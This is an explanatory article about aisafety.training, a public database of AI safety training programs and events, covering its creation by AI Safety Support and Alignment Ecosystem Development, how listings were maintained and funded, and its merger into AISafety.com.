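# aisafety.training: a public database of AI safety training programs, courses and events

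## What aisafety.training was, who made it and how a newcomer used it

aisafety.training was a public web page that listed courses, fellowships, conferences and other events in AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It opened in January 2023. AI Safety Support, an organization that gave free career coaching to people entering the field, compiled the database behind the page. Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a mostly volunteer group that makes websites for people working on AI safety, built the page itself and took over the upkeep. From May 2024 the listings and newsletter moved into AISafety.com, a larger resource site that still maintains their successor.

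The page existed because many small organizations run AI safety training, each on its own website, and their short application periods fall at different times of year and are easy to miss. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, set a deadline of 29 January 2023 for Intro to ML Safety, an eight-week online course for people who already knew deep learning. That spring Apart, a group that runs research hackathons, told its newsletter readers about a one-week program in London with ten days left to apply. In the same list of opportunities, Apart referred readers to aisafety.training for conferences.

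The programs also differ widely in what they require of participants. A facilitated course is roughly a reading group with a syllabus and a discussion leader. Participants in AI Safety Fundamentals, the standard first course in the field, read for three and a half hours and talk with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week for eight weeks, according to *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?*, an answer on the question-and-answer site AISafety.info. A fellowship is closer to a job. Fellows do research as part of a cohort for some weeks or months, usually with a mentor and often with a stipend. SERI MATS, the best-known fellowship at the time, set aside four weeks for learning a single research agenda. A bootcamp is short, full-time training in a practical skill, most often machine-learning engineering.

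The people behind the page believed that news of training programs and events spread largely by word of mouth. That works tolerably for someone who already has friends in the field, but most newcomers don't. AI Safety Support's *Announcing aisafety.training* (2023) gave two aims: to make it easier for newcomers to enter the field and to reduce reliance on word of mouth. AI Safety Support offered no figures and was presenting its own remedy, though its staff had spent a lot of time on calls with newcomers. The team behind AISafety.com later described a similar problem in *Resources for AI Safety*, writing that people often told them they had trouble finding the right resources. One reader of the 2023 announcement looked forward to a single website replacing all of their AI safety bookmarks.

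### From a shared calendar to a public page

AI Safety Support started in May 2020 as an initiative with a web page and became an incorporated association in Australia that October. In a November post, it described itself as two people who had spent most of their working time on the project since the spring and depended on donations to continue. They wanted to help early-career researchers and people switching from other careers meet the community and find out whether the work suited them. They ran online discussion days twice a month, were testing a scheme to match mentors with mentees, and offered a call to anyone new to AI safety.

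They also kept a shared calendar of every online AI safety event they knew of, including other people's, and asked readers to report any that were missing. They were assembling a separate list of undated material, such as study guides and research agendas. The later page has the same features: a dated list, an undated list, a request for additions and a conversation with a person. The database probably grew out of the calendar, though the 2023 announcement does not mention the calendar.

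The announcement mentions an internal document that AI Safety Support had maintained "for some time" and used in its free coaching calls. When a caller asked what to do next, such a document would let the coach check which programs were open that month instead of having to remember a few dozen deadlines. Publishing it let people look up the same information without booking a call.

JJ Hepburn, who co-ran AI Safety Support, announced the public version on 17 January 2023 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The date and author come from the forum's index page, *AI safety resources and materials*. The same text appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a large AI safety readership. The short post included three screenshots, which Hepburn warned would soon be out of date. Hepburn also pointed readers to a form for adding missing programs and an email address for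 corrections, and asked for volunteers to spend a few hours a week on upkeep. On 20 February, Hepburn added that readers could now sign up for automatic emails about new and updated entries. Subscribers could choose daily or weekly messages, which were separate from AI Safety Support's monthly newsletter. The newsletter also listed upcoming events.

### Who did what

It is fairly clear who did what, because the two organizations' accounts agree. Alignment Ecosystem Development (2024) wrote on a fundraising page that the site rested on a database from AI Safety Support, and that AED had developed the front end (the part of a website that visitors see and use) and continued to maintain it. Groups have reason to claim credit when raising funds, so AED's crediting someone else with the database is some evidence that its account is accurate. Hepburn's announcement fits this account. It directed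 prospective helpers to AED's server on Discord, a group-chat service, where work on the site was under way, so AED was involved from the first day.

AED had little formal structure. It kept a list of projects that volunteers could work on in their spare time, and it held monthly calls where people pitched or joined projects. The pseudonymous organizer most closely associated with the group, plex, asked for pitches of about five minutes for projects that needed only a few hours of a developer's time each week. The group funded itself for most of its history.

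Two posts credit plex with the front end of aisafety.training and AI Safety Support (AISS) with the data. The first, plex's *ea.domains*, introduced a collection of internet domain names related to AI risk. Plex had been buying them before speculators could, and was offering the spare ones free to useful projects. The post lists aisafety.training among the domains already in use, as a "frontend" for AI Safety Support's list. The second is *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* by Hamish McDoodles, who made a map of AI safety organizations. He recommended the site to his readers on 6 April 2023 and attributed the timeline to plex, "using AISS's database". Neither post shows whether plex wrote the code alone or with other AED volunteers.

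The domain post also suggests how the two halves came together. One of the unused names was alignment.courses, which plex suggested using for a list of all training programs, with an answer from an existing FAQ project as the data source. So plex had already wanted a site of this kind and had been thinking about where the entries would come from. AI Safety Support had a better set of entries but no public page for them. This account is an inference from the two texts, but the groups clearly did each other favors. In *A living document of AI safety communities*, plex and a co-author thanked Hepburn for supplying the domain name for the communities list, another AED project.

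No funder seems to have commissioned the front end. Plex reported spending $1,542.62 on domains for projects outside the giveaway list, probably including this one, and described a policy of building useful things first and hoping somebody would pay for them afterwards.

### The page as a newcomer met it

A copy of the page's text survives on urlscan.io, a service that records what a web address displays. The scan is dated 1 January with no year, but it was almost certainly made in 2024. The page has a link for email updates, which Hepburn announced in February 2023, and a search index held the scan by 9 August 2024. The only 1 January between those dates was in 2024. The page also promotes AI Safety Quest, a volunteer advice service whose web address was still unclaimed when plex published the list of spare domains.

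*aisafety.training* opened with a one-line description, an invitation to book a free call, and links for subscribing, self-study, adding an entry and sending corrections. Below these, the site showed the database in three displays.

The first, headed "Open Applications", was for people who wanted to know what they could apply to now. Hepburn's original screenshot of it was titled "Application Deadlines". On the day of the announcement, newcomers had twelve days left to apply for Intro to ML Safety, so that course would have been one of the more urgent entries if it was listed. The page also had a "Deadline not found" label, presumably for programs that were taking applications but whose deadline the maintainers could not find.

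The second display was a timeline of when programs would run, which someone planning around a job or university term needs to know as well as the application deadlines. In a note under the heading, the maintainers warned that dates might be wrong for programs they had entered before the organizers announced the dates, and told visitors to rely on each program's own website. The third display was a table of upcoming entries.

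All three could draw on one set of records because the database was kept in Airtable, an online service that stores information in tables, much as a spreadsheet does. Each row is a record of a program or event, and each column holds one kind of fact about it, such as a name, a start date or an application deadline. The owner of a table can define any number of "views", which are saved rules about which rows to show, in what order and in what form. One view might show only the rows whose deadline hasn't passed, sorted by deadline. Another might draw each row as a bar running from its start date to its end date. Views don't hold copies of the data, so if a maintainer changes a deadline in the table, every view that includes that row changes too.

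Airtable also lets the owner display a view inside another website, as an embed, and create a form that adds a visitor's answers to the table as a new row. The whole page very likely worked this way. Its footer and its sign-up for email alerts both linked to Airtable. The urlscan copy shows the headings of the three displays with no program names beneath them, as one would expect if the entries loaded separately from Airtable's servers. In *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, Robertson (2026), who works on AISafety.com, described the page that succeeded this one as "basically a collection of Airtable embeds", and he did not mean it as praise. The design was still sensible for volunteers with little money, because they had to build only a page around the database and Airtable supplied the rest.

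Hepburn's announcement named a second kind of user, "field builders", who organize courses, conferences and local groups. They could use the timeline as a shared calendar to schedule a workshop when it wouldn't compete with other events for participants and speakers. Provisional dates are more useful to organizers than to applicants, because organizers pick a week months ahead, often before other events have confirmed their dates. But a wrong provisional date could also cause a clash, so the advice to check each program's own site applied to organizers too.

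Newcomers couldn't tell from a list of dates which program suited them. AISafety.com didn't add each program's entry requirements and cost or stipend until 2026, and Robertson, describing that change, called the earlier information limited. The free call partly made up for this. At launch, AI Safety Support offered these calls itself. By the time of the scan, the page sent people to AI Safety Quest, which AED had incubated and was funding. In a recruitment notice, AI Safety Quest describes its "Navigation Calls" as short advising sessions for people interested in entering the field, run by volunteers who commit at least three hours a week for six months.

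### Studying without a place on a course

Below the database was a section on self-study. Facilitated courses usually had far more applicants than places, but the materials were free to read and plenty of other people wanted to learn, so the page suggested that visitors form their own study groups. They could pick a course and then look for partners in the study-buddies channel of the AI Alignment Slack, a group-chat workspace, or join a "Quest Party" through AI Safety Quest. The Slack was an old AI Safety Support resource. Andrei Alexandru had created it, and by 2020 the organization was helping it grow and it had a channel for finding study partners.

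The suggested reading ranged from a 20-day book and article challenge to the long annotated bibliography of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center. It included two versions of AI Safety Fundamentals, one on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) and one on governance. People rejected from the facilitated version could study the same syllabus without a facilitator. The reading also included an eight-week curriculum on key ideas in AI risk from PIBBSS, a research group, and a collection of resources that the organization Arkose had tested on AI researchers.

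A separate group of materials was for people who wanted to do technical work. It included Intro to ML Safety as 40 hours of recorded lectures with readings and assignments, so students who missed the January deadline could still study the content, though without the cohort or the teaching. The other materials were harder. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator taught machine-learning engineering for alignment jobs, while Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum assumed a strong quantitative background and covered developments up to July 2022. A toolkit from Alignment Jam introduced interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

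The page warned students taking these courses against "drifting into a purely capabilities enhancing role", meaning a job that makes AI systems more powerful without making them safer. An engineer who can train and analyze large models for safety research can do the same for a company that mainly wants a better product, and the company may well pay more. The page recommended the courses anyway, but didn't explain how to avoid this drift.

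## How the listings were kept current

Keeping an entry accurate takes longer than the few minutes needed to add it. Organizers extend deadlines, move courses online and settle their dates late, and few think to tell whoever runs the list, so the maintainers of aisafety.training had to keep rechecking existing entries.

AI Safety Support described most of the work in January 2023, when it was looking for volunteers. Volunteers would check the places where organizers might have announced something, accept additions that visitors sent through the form, and make corrections that arrived by email. The maintainers also entered some programs before the organizers had announced dates, so somebody had to fill in the real dates later. AI Safety Support wanted volunteers to give a few hours a week "consistently". The regularity probably mattered more than the number of hours, since a long session one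 week would miss a program announced the next.

Reading the announcements was probably the most important of these jobs. Visitors can only send in a program if they know about both the program and the list, and the organizer of a new bootcamp may never have heard of the list. Some of this reading is visible in replies that Bryce Robertson, who leads AED, posted on the forums organizers use. In one EA Forum reply, he told another user that he had "updated it on aisafety.training". In a later one, he thanked someone for a summary of upcoming events and said he had added the missing ones to the successor list on AISafety.com. On LessWrong, he replied to a call for applications to the AI Security Bootcamp, a course planned for August 2025, and said he had added it to the list and the newsletter.

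One entry in the AISafety.com newsletter shows how much a listing can change. On 19 February 2026, *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026) listed the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar, a month-long program for newcomers starting in Prague on 28 April, with no deadline. According to a note on 16 April, people could now also attend online, and the organizers had extended the deadline to 24 April. Anyone who had ruled out the seminar because they couldn't spend a month in Prague now had eight days to apply. A maintainer who copied the details correctly in February but never checked them again would have left those people thinking they had to attend in person.

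### From ad hoc updates to a schedule

Robertson put the upkeep of the successor list on a schedule in about February 2025. In *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes*, he admitted that maintenance had until recently been "largely ad hoc", meaning that the team made updates when it happened to learn they were needed. He then listed how often the team planned to check each part of AISafety.com. He presented the schedule as a minimum, because the team would still fix errors as soon as it heard of them. The post's date is estimated from the ages LessWrong displays beside his comments, and a search index held the EA Forum copy by April 2025.

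| What the team checks | How often | Longest an error should last |
|---|---|---|
| New events and training programs | Twice a week | 3 or 4 days |
| Missing dates and changed application deadlines | Every 2 weeks | 14 days |
| Whether funders are accepting applications | Every 2 weeks | 14 days |
| Broken links on the map of organizations | Every month | About a month |
| Courses and communities | Every 3 months | About 3 months |

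The last column is an inference from the schedule, not a promise from Robertson. It assumes that the team spaces its checks evenly and catches everything each time. If the two weekly checks fell on Monday and Tuesday, a program announced on Tuesday evening would wait six days. A program announced somewhere the team doesn't read could stay off the list until somebody sent it in.

People who rely on the newsletter can wait longer. A program that just missed a check might take four days to reach the list and, if an issue had just gone out, another week to reach subscribers. The total wait is eleven days at worst, or about seven if the team always checks right before sending an issue.

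The different intervals make sense, because a reading list from last year is still mostly useful, while a deadline from last month is useless. Robertson also planned to ask the owners of active projects for updates every six months, and perhaps community organizers too. The job listings needed no sweep, because they were a filtered copy of the database run by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, and updated automatically. The schedule lists no such feed for training programs, presumably because nobody else kept a complete enough list to copy.

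Robertson published a plan but no log of completed checks, so it's hard to know how closely the team followed it. Twenty issues of the newsletter went out between 29 January and 12 June 2026, one for every week and never more than about nine days apart, so somebody was regularly looking for new programs. The newsletter is much weaker evidence that the team checked deadlines every two weeks, because those checks would mostly show up in the list itself.

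### How long readers had to apply

A deadline that stays wrong for two weeks would hardly matter if applications stayed open for six months. They usually don't. The issue of 5 June 2026 listed 12 new training programs, 10 of them with deadlines:

- Lens Academy's online course on superintelligence closed in 2 days and an introduction to cooperative AI in 7.
- An AI security bootcamp in Las Vegas closed in 16 days, and the August session of the Iliad Intensive, a mathematical course in alignment, in 17.
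- Four bootcamps run by ML4Good closed in 26 days.
- Two programs that Iliad was running in London closed in 47 and 52 days.

The median is 26 days. For a reader who relied on a monthly newsletter, as AI Safety Support's was in 2023, eight of the ten programs would have closed before the next issue if they had appeared just after one went out. The median makes the situation look a little better than it was, because ML4Good's four bootcamps shared one deadline. Counting them once lowers the median to 17 days.

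The deadlines in that unusually large issue were not especially short. The 14 issues from 12 March to 12 June list 52 new training programs, 45 of them with a deadline. The median deadline was 18 days after the issue date, with 39 programs closing within 30 days and 12 within two weeks. The count starts on 12 March because the six earlier issues give a deadline for only one of their 32 programs.

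If programs appear evenly through the month, one that closes 18 days after it appears has an 18-in-30 chance of still being open when the next monthly email arrives. The same calculation for all 45 deadlines suggests that a monthly email would come too late for about 16 programs and a weekly email for about one. The monthly email would probably miss more in practice, because an applicant who hears about a fellowship the day before it closes still has to write the application.

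These figures measure how much notice newsletter readers got, not how long organizers accepted applications, because organizers may have announced their programs days or weeks before the newsletter did. On 5 March the newsletter listed the April session of the Iliad Intensive with a deadline of 6 March. On 21 May it listed a puzzle contest that BlueDot Impact, a course provider, had opened on 14 May. An issue sent on the evening of 23 April included an online seminar held that day. The newsletter alone doesn't show whether the organizer announced late or the team found out late in each case.

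The two-week interval for checking deadlines looks long against a median of 18 days. If an organizer extends a deadline the day after a check, the list could show the program as closed for most of the extra time. AFFINE's applicants had eight days between the newsletter's note and the new deadline, so a maintainer who relied only on the two-weekly check could have missed the extension. If an organizer brings a deadline forward, readers who trust the list may apply too late. Organizers and visitors can help with both problems by sending corrections.

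### Errors and how to spot them

Some errors come from entering a program early, a risk noted on the old page. Every bar on a timeline needs a start and an end, so a guess can look as exact as a confirmed date. The newsletter's writers can be vaguer. In 2026 they gave a US policy program's dates as "early September – early December" and wrote that a mathematical research fellowship would begin on 1 June "at latest". Readers can tell from this wording that they should check the dates again, but they can only tell whether an exact date is confirmed by opening the program's own website.

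Seven of the 52 programs in the newsletter's March to June issues were listed without a deadline. One took applications on a rolling basis, and another wouldn't open applications until two weeks after the issue came out. The other five just had no date, including the July session in New York of CAMBRIA, a full-time course in machine learning for aspiring safety researchers. The newsletter covers newly announced events and programs, as AISafety.com's team explained in *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs*, and it seldom updates old ones. The 20 issues from 2026 contain one note about a changed deadline, for AFFINE. A subscriber interested in CAMBRIA would have had to check the list or CAMBRIA's website to find out when to apply.

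Missing dates probably also make dead entries more likely. Software can hide a program once its listed deadline has passed, but an entry without a deadline stays up until a person notices that the program has finished.

Entries can also become outdated even when their dates are correct. A list on AISafety.info, *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?*, still has SERI MATS under its old name. By May 2026 the program was called MATS, and fellows spent ten weeks doing research in Berkeley or London. The same list describes AI Safety Fundamentals as an eight-week course, but by January 2026 BlueDot Impact, which had run it, was advertising five- and six-week courses under other names. The list refers readers to AISafety.com for current programs and application dates, but anyone who reads only the descriptions will get an outdated picture of the field. Readers who recognize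 an old name can tell that an entry may be outdated, but newcomers generally won't recognize it.

A maintainer can keep some listings that are no longer active. AISafety.com's *Media channels*, a list of blogs, newsletters and similar sources, includes the blog of Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, with a note that its last post on AI was in 2023. The old posts may still be worth reading, and the note lets readers know not to expect regular new ones.

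Each resource page showed the date of its last update, but for a while the date was hard to find. When Robertson posted his schedule, one reader had been about to suggest adding a date before coming across the existing one by accident. The reader recommended moving the "Last updated" line to the top of each page, under the title, arguing that otherwise nobody would know the team was doing all this work. Robertson agreed and moved it on every resource page. A 2026 preview of the site's front page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, also shows how long ago individual lists were updated. The label for the map of organizations read "Updated 5 days ago".

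Such a label shows that somebody changed the list recently, but other entries may have gone unchecked for much longer, particularly in a list that the team sweeps every three months. A reader can better judge whether a program's entry is current by following its link and comparing the deadline there with the listed one. Two or three mismatches would be a good reason to distrust the other entries.

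### Who did the work and who paid

The 14 issues from March to June 2026 contain only about 130 events and programs, or roughly nine a week, each with a date, a place and a description of two or three sentences. Volunteers could plausibly write those entries in the few hours a week that AI Safety Support asked of them in 2023. Finding new entries and rechecking older ones takes more time, and few people are eager to volunteer for that work. A maintainer who checks 60 deadlines and finds that none has changed has nothing to show for it, unlike a developer who builds a page over a weekend.

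In 2024, Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), until then mostly self-funded, tried to raise money for this sort of work so that some of its volunteers could take on full-time roles. Donors gave $13,965. AED also set up a separate page for AISafety.com, *AISafety.com Fundraiser*, which showed $0 raised toward a first milestone of $100. The page said that volunteers had built the site on "a shoestring budget", with the project's lead, Søren Elverlin, paying out of pocket. *AISafety.com*, the May 2024 post that introduced the site, likewise names Elverlin as owner and funder and thanks 18 volunteers. It credits Robertson with "QA [quality assurance] and resources".

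More regular money came later from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker that supports work on the long-term survival of sentient life. According to a draft of AISafety.com's *About us* page, the project runs on about $100,000 a year from SFF, which covers one full-time and one part-time salary (1.25 full-time equivalents) and costs such as web hosting. At that rate, the money from AED's 2024 fundraiser would have lasted about seven weeks. The draft still has placeholder text where plex's biography should be, so its figures may have changed before publication.

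The grantmaker's own records make the draft's figure more credible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended $91,000 for AED from the funder Jaan Tallinn. In the S-Process, SFF's method for choosing grants, several evaluators estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant and then discuss their estimates. Evaluators on the main track accounted for $86,000 of AED's recommendation. AED had already been awarded $10,000 of the total as an advance. The grant was for AED's general support, and AED has other projects, so the $91,000 wasn't for the listings alone. It was also small for the round, in which SFF recommended $34.33 million in all.

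Volunteers still do a lot for AISafety.com, but their work is mostly different from before. According to the draft, more than 30 volunteers contribute project by project, typically in development, design and user research. Once a year, some of them join the core team for a long weekend to improve the site. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* included an invitation to the 2026 gathering, planned for 17–20 September at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England. Visitors can also suggest listings and corrections, much as they could on the old page.

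Paid staff probably do the routine checking now. The draft doesn't assign it to anyone, but Robertson is the project manager, published the schedule and wrote the replies about adding programs. In 2023 AI Safety Support hoped to find volunteers for this job. Paid staff can more easily promise two checks a week, but the promise then depends on very few people and mostly on one grantmaker.

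## How the list was merged into AISafety.com and what replaced it

AISafety.com took over the listings in two steps in May 2024. On 3 May, Robertson announced in *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs* that the team had combined the newsletters of aisafety.training and aisafety.events into one weekly email. He added that AISafety.com now had a combined page as well.

There is little on record about aisafety.events. Robertson wrote that the same team had built both sites to make events and programs easier to find, and the name suggests that aisafety.events didn't list courses or fellowships. The two sites still overlapped, because aisafety.training also listed conferences and other events. Anyone who wanted to hear about everything had to subscribe to both newsletters and probably saw some entries twice.

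Robertson planned four sections for the new email: events, training programs, date changes and open calls. The four issues of *AI Safety Events & Training* from 21 May to 12 June 2026 have only the first two.

In the second step, about two weeks after the first, the team presented AISafety.com as a "list-of-lists". An audio version of the launch post, *AISafety.com*, came out on 18 May. The team had adapted much of the site from AED projects, including the events and training page, the communities list and the map of organizations. The reading guide came from AISafety.info. The old training page's CC-BY license made the list legally easy to reuse, since it lets anyone reuse material if they credit the source. The launch post's credits mention AED but not AI Safety Support, which had compiled the original database.

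The domain was much older than the site the team launched in 2024. According to the draft *About us* page, Søren Elverlin founded AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought AISafety.com the following year. He also runs an AI safety reading group that has met more than 300 times. Robertson closed his video agency to work on AI safety after GPT-4 came out in 2023. Melissa Samworth designs the pages, and plex is listed as founder and advisor. Robertson and plex also worked on AED, so the merger moved the list between two projects that shared key people.

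### The old address

It is unclear whether aisafety.training now redirects to AISafety.com, or when any redirect began. Robertson didn't mention one when he announced the merger, and neither did the team when it announced the later redesigns. The urlscan copy of the old page, headed AI Safety Training, shows the address serving its own content, but that copy almost certainly dates from four months before the merger.

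Several older pages still point to the old address, including the 2023 announcement by AI Safety Support and *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. Both are forum posts, which authors rarely revise years later. A more recent example is Failure First's directory entry *AI Safety Support (AISafety.training)*, which lists the project as active and was last checked on 22 March 2026. The entry is weak evidence that the old site was still running, because the compilers added it in a first pass and planned to verify it later. They also treated the organization and the website as one program founded in 2022, which is the wrong year for both.

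AISafety.info's answer, *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?*, already links to AISafety.com instead. Unless the old address redirects, outdated links may take some newcomers to a page that nobody updates, or to no page at all. The newsletter could cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because its issues still linked to the combined events and training page in June 2026, shortly before the team split that page in two.

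### Two redesigns

The team redesigned the homepage first, in about November 2025. (Both redesign dates are estimates based on the post ages shown on the EA Forum.) In *New homepage for AI safety resources* (2025), Robertson wrote that the previous version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". He wanted the new one to lead people to the pages most relevant to them. The team was also considering a chatbot that would suggest resources based on a visitor's goals, skills and location, and he asked readers for feedback on the idea.

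A preview from spring 2026, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, shows how the homepage narrows the options. Several lists come with one recommended entry and a short reason for it, so a newcomer can follow a suggestion without opening the full list. For example, BlueDot Impact's courses are the "Standard intro course", and the AI Alignment Slack is the "Largest real-time community". Events and training programs come first on the page, with a free conference in Oxford that welcomed people without experience. The suggestions depend on someone's judgment, though, and the recommended funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AISafety.com. It may well deserve the spot, but readers should know about the connection.

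The team redesigned the listings in about August 2026. Robertson described the earlier page as a collection of Airtable embeds in the announcement, *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*. The team made separate pages for events and training programs, and added the entry bar (how much experience a program expects) and the cost or stipend.

Applicants need those details more than people looking for an evening talk do. The newsletter of 5 June 2026 listed the Iliad Fellowship, for researchers with a doctorate or equivalent experience in mathematics, physics or a related field, and ML4Good's technical bootcamps, which welcomed people from all backgrounds. Both were training programs with July deadlines, so a list of only names and dates would make them look equally suitable for a beginner.

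The team also added a list of recurring training programs, which it said people had long requested. This helps anyone who has just missed a deadline. MATS, for example, ran a fellowship in summer 2026 and took applications for its autumn round until 7 June. Between application rounds, a list of upcoming programs may not include MATS, so a newcomer might not learn that it exists. The new list is probably also easier to maintain, because programs change their dates more often than they stop running.

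Around October 2026, Robertson responded to a forum user's request by creating two feeds, which are files that news-reading software checks for new entries. One lists events and the other lists training programs, so readers can now follow just one kind of listing, much as they could before the newsletters merged.

The team planned more improvements for its annual hackathon, in Blackpool in September 2026. Participants were to form small teams on the first day and choose their own projects. The organizers wanted designers, developers and people who could publicize the site and its individual pages. They don't appear to have published the results. Robertson had also posted about an AISafety.com hackathon in 2025.

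### Does one site work better than several?

Newcomers often need more than a list of programs. Someone rejected from a fellowship may want a self-study course, a local group or a call with an advisor, and AISafety.com has a page for each. The merger also made upkeep simpler. One team can check all the lists on one schedule, and organizers don't have to work out which of two sites to send an event to.

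Robertson reported in the 2025 redesign post that many regular users knew of only one or two of the site's ten resource pages, and that they often found the others useful when the team showed them. He didn't say how many people the team interviewed or how it chose them, so it's hard to know how common the problem was.

This finding suggests that moving lists onto one site isn't enough to make people discover them. It doesn't mean that the merger made things worse, since a regular visitor to aisafety.training may have known just as little about the communities list when it was on a separate site. One possible cause is that visitors had to scroll down the front page to reach the menu, which a reader asked the team to move to the top in May 2024. The 2025 redesign made the pages more prominent in the top navigation, but the team hasn't reported whether regular users now know more of them.

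Some people who coach newcomers have a different objection, that long lists of links overwhelm the people they are supposed to help. In an EA Forum discussion, someone involved with AI Safety Quest, the volunteer advice service, argued that such lists tend to be either too general or too long, because what a person should read depends on their seniority, previous career, location and family commitments, among other things. AI Safety Quest therefore settled on a short list of introductory resources that were unlikely to change. Linda Linsefors gives similar advice on her own reference page, *Lots of links*, where she suggests that overwhelmed newcomers contact AI Safety Quest, or look at the highlighted links and ignore the rest.

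The redesigns partly address this objection. A single recommendation is easier to act on than a list of fifty, and the entry bar lets people rule out programs quickly. But neither is enough for a software engineer with two children to decide whether to apply for a residential fellowship or start with an evening course. The chatbot might have tried to give that kind of advice.

Coaches can also make the site's long list easier for newcomers to use by going through it with them. A commenter from AI Safety Quest wrote under the redesign announcement that its volunteer advisors shared AISafety.com more than any other resource, and that a guided tour of the site could fill about a third of their calls. Another person with coaching experience wrote in the EA Forum discussion that they gave most people the same links, and that explaining in person why a resource suited someone seemed to help.

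### Evidence that people use it

The AI Safety Quest comment is a fairly direct report that the site was used, because the commenter was describing the service's own calls. AED funded the service, though, so its advisors had more reason than most to know about the site. The comment doesn't show whether callers returned to the site or applied for anything they found there.

A recommendation from 80,000 Hours is better evidence that people outside the team value the site. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, its list of 67 resources first published in June 2025, puts AISafety.com at the top of the "Overviews" section. 80,000 Hours consulted its advisors to highlight the resources they most commonly recommended. It isn't completely independent of AISafety.com, which republishes part of its job board. It recommends the site as an overview of the field, but for fellowships it links directly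 to ten programs rather than to AISafety.com's training list.

At launch, the AISafety.com team asked readers for "brutally honest" estimates of how likely they were to use the site within a year and to send it to someone else. One person gave a 90% chance of sending it to someone but thought they were unlikely to use it much themselves because they already knew many of the resources. This is one person's forecast, but it fits the two recommendations from advisors. Experienced people may help the site mainly by sharing it with others.

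The requests for changes are probably the best evidence about the training listings in particular. People had asked for a list of recurring programs for some time, and someone asked for a separate feed only weeks after the new pages opened. These people were using the listings closely enough to notice what was missing, but there may be only a handful of them, and satisfied visitors seldom write in.

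The team doesn't appear to have published visitor numbers for the site, subscriber numbers for the newsletter, or a count of people who joined a program they found there. So public information doesn't show whether the merger brought the listings a larger audience, which was one of Robertson's hopes for the combined newsletter.

### Other listings

The effective altruism movement's opportunities board covers several causes, including AI safety. Its entries can include a deadline and a location. One entry, titled *Various*, links to a separate list of more than 60 fellowships in AI safety, governance and neighboring fields, which readers can filter by location, timing, pay and eligibility. According to a note beneath the entry, AI generated its description, with no indication of whether a person checked it first. Readers are asked to report inconsistencies. The board is more useful than AISafety.com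 to somebody who hasn't yet chosen a cause.

AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* relies more on software and refreshes every week. It covers fellowships, meetups and academic workshops, including deadlines for submitting papers. The tracker ranks entries by a "salience" score, based on factors such as how soon something starts, how relevant the topic is and how reliable the software rates the source. A well-known program can therefore rank near the top even when applications are closed, as MATS's summer fellowship did in a copy from spring 2026. It scored 0.90, and the highest score shown was 1.00. The software had also marked a program on AI evaluation as open when it had been running since 1 February, which a person checking the entry would probably have noticed.

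The tracker is more open than AISafety.com about where its entries come from. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *Sources & transparency*, which seems to describe the same system under another name, lists 54 active sources and shows which ones the software failed to read. Three were failing at the end of April 2026. The software had also flagged a meetup group that no longer existed and a website whose domain seemed to have expired. Robertson's published schedule for AISafety.com has no comparable list of the places his team checks. One of the tracker's sources is a weekly newsletter that collects AI safety events from around the world, quite possibly AISafety.com's own. If so, the automated list depends partly on people finding and describing the events first.
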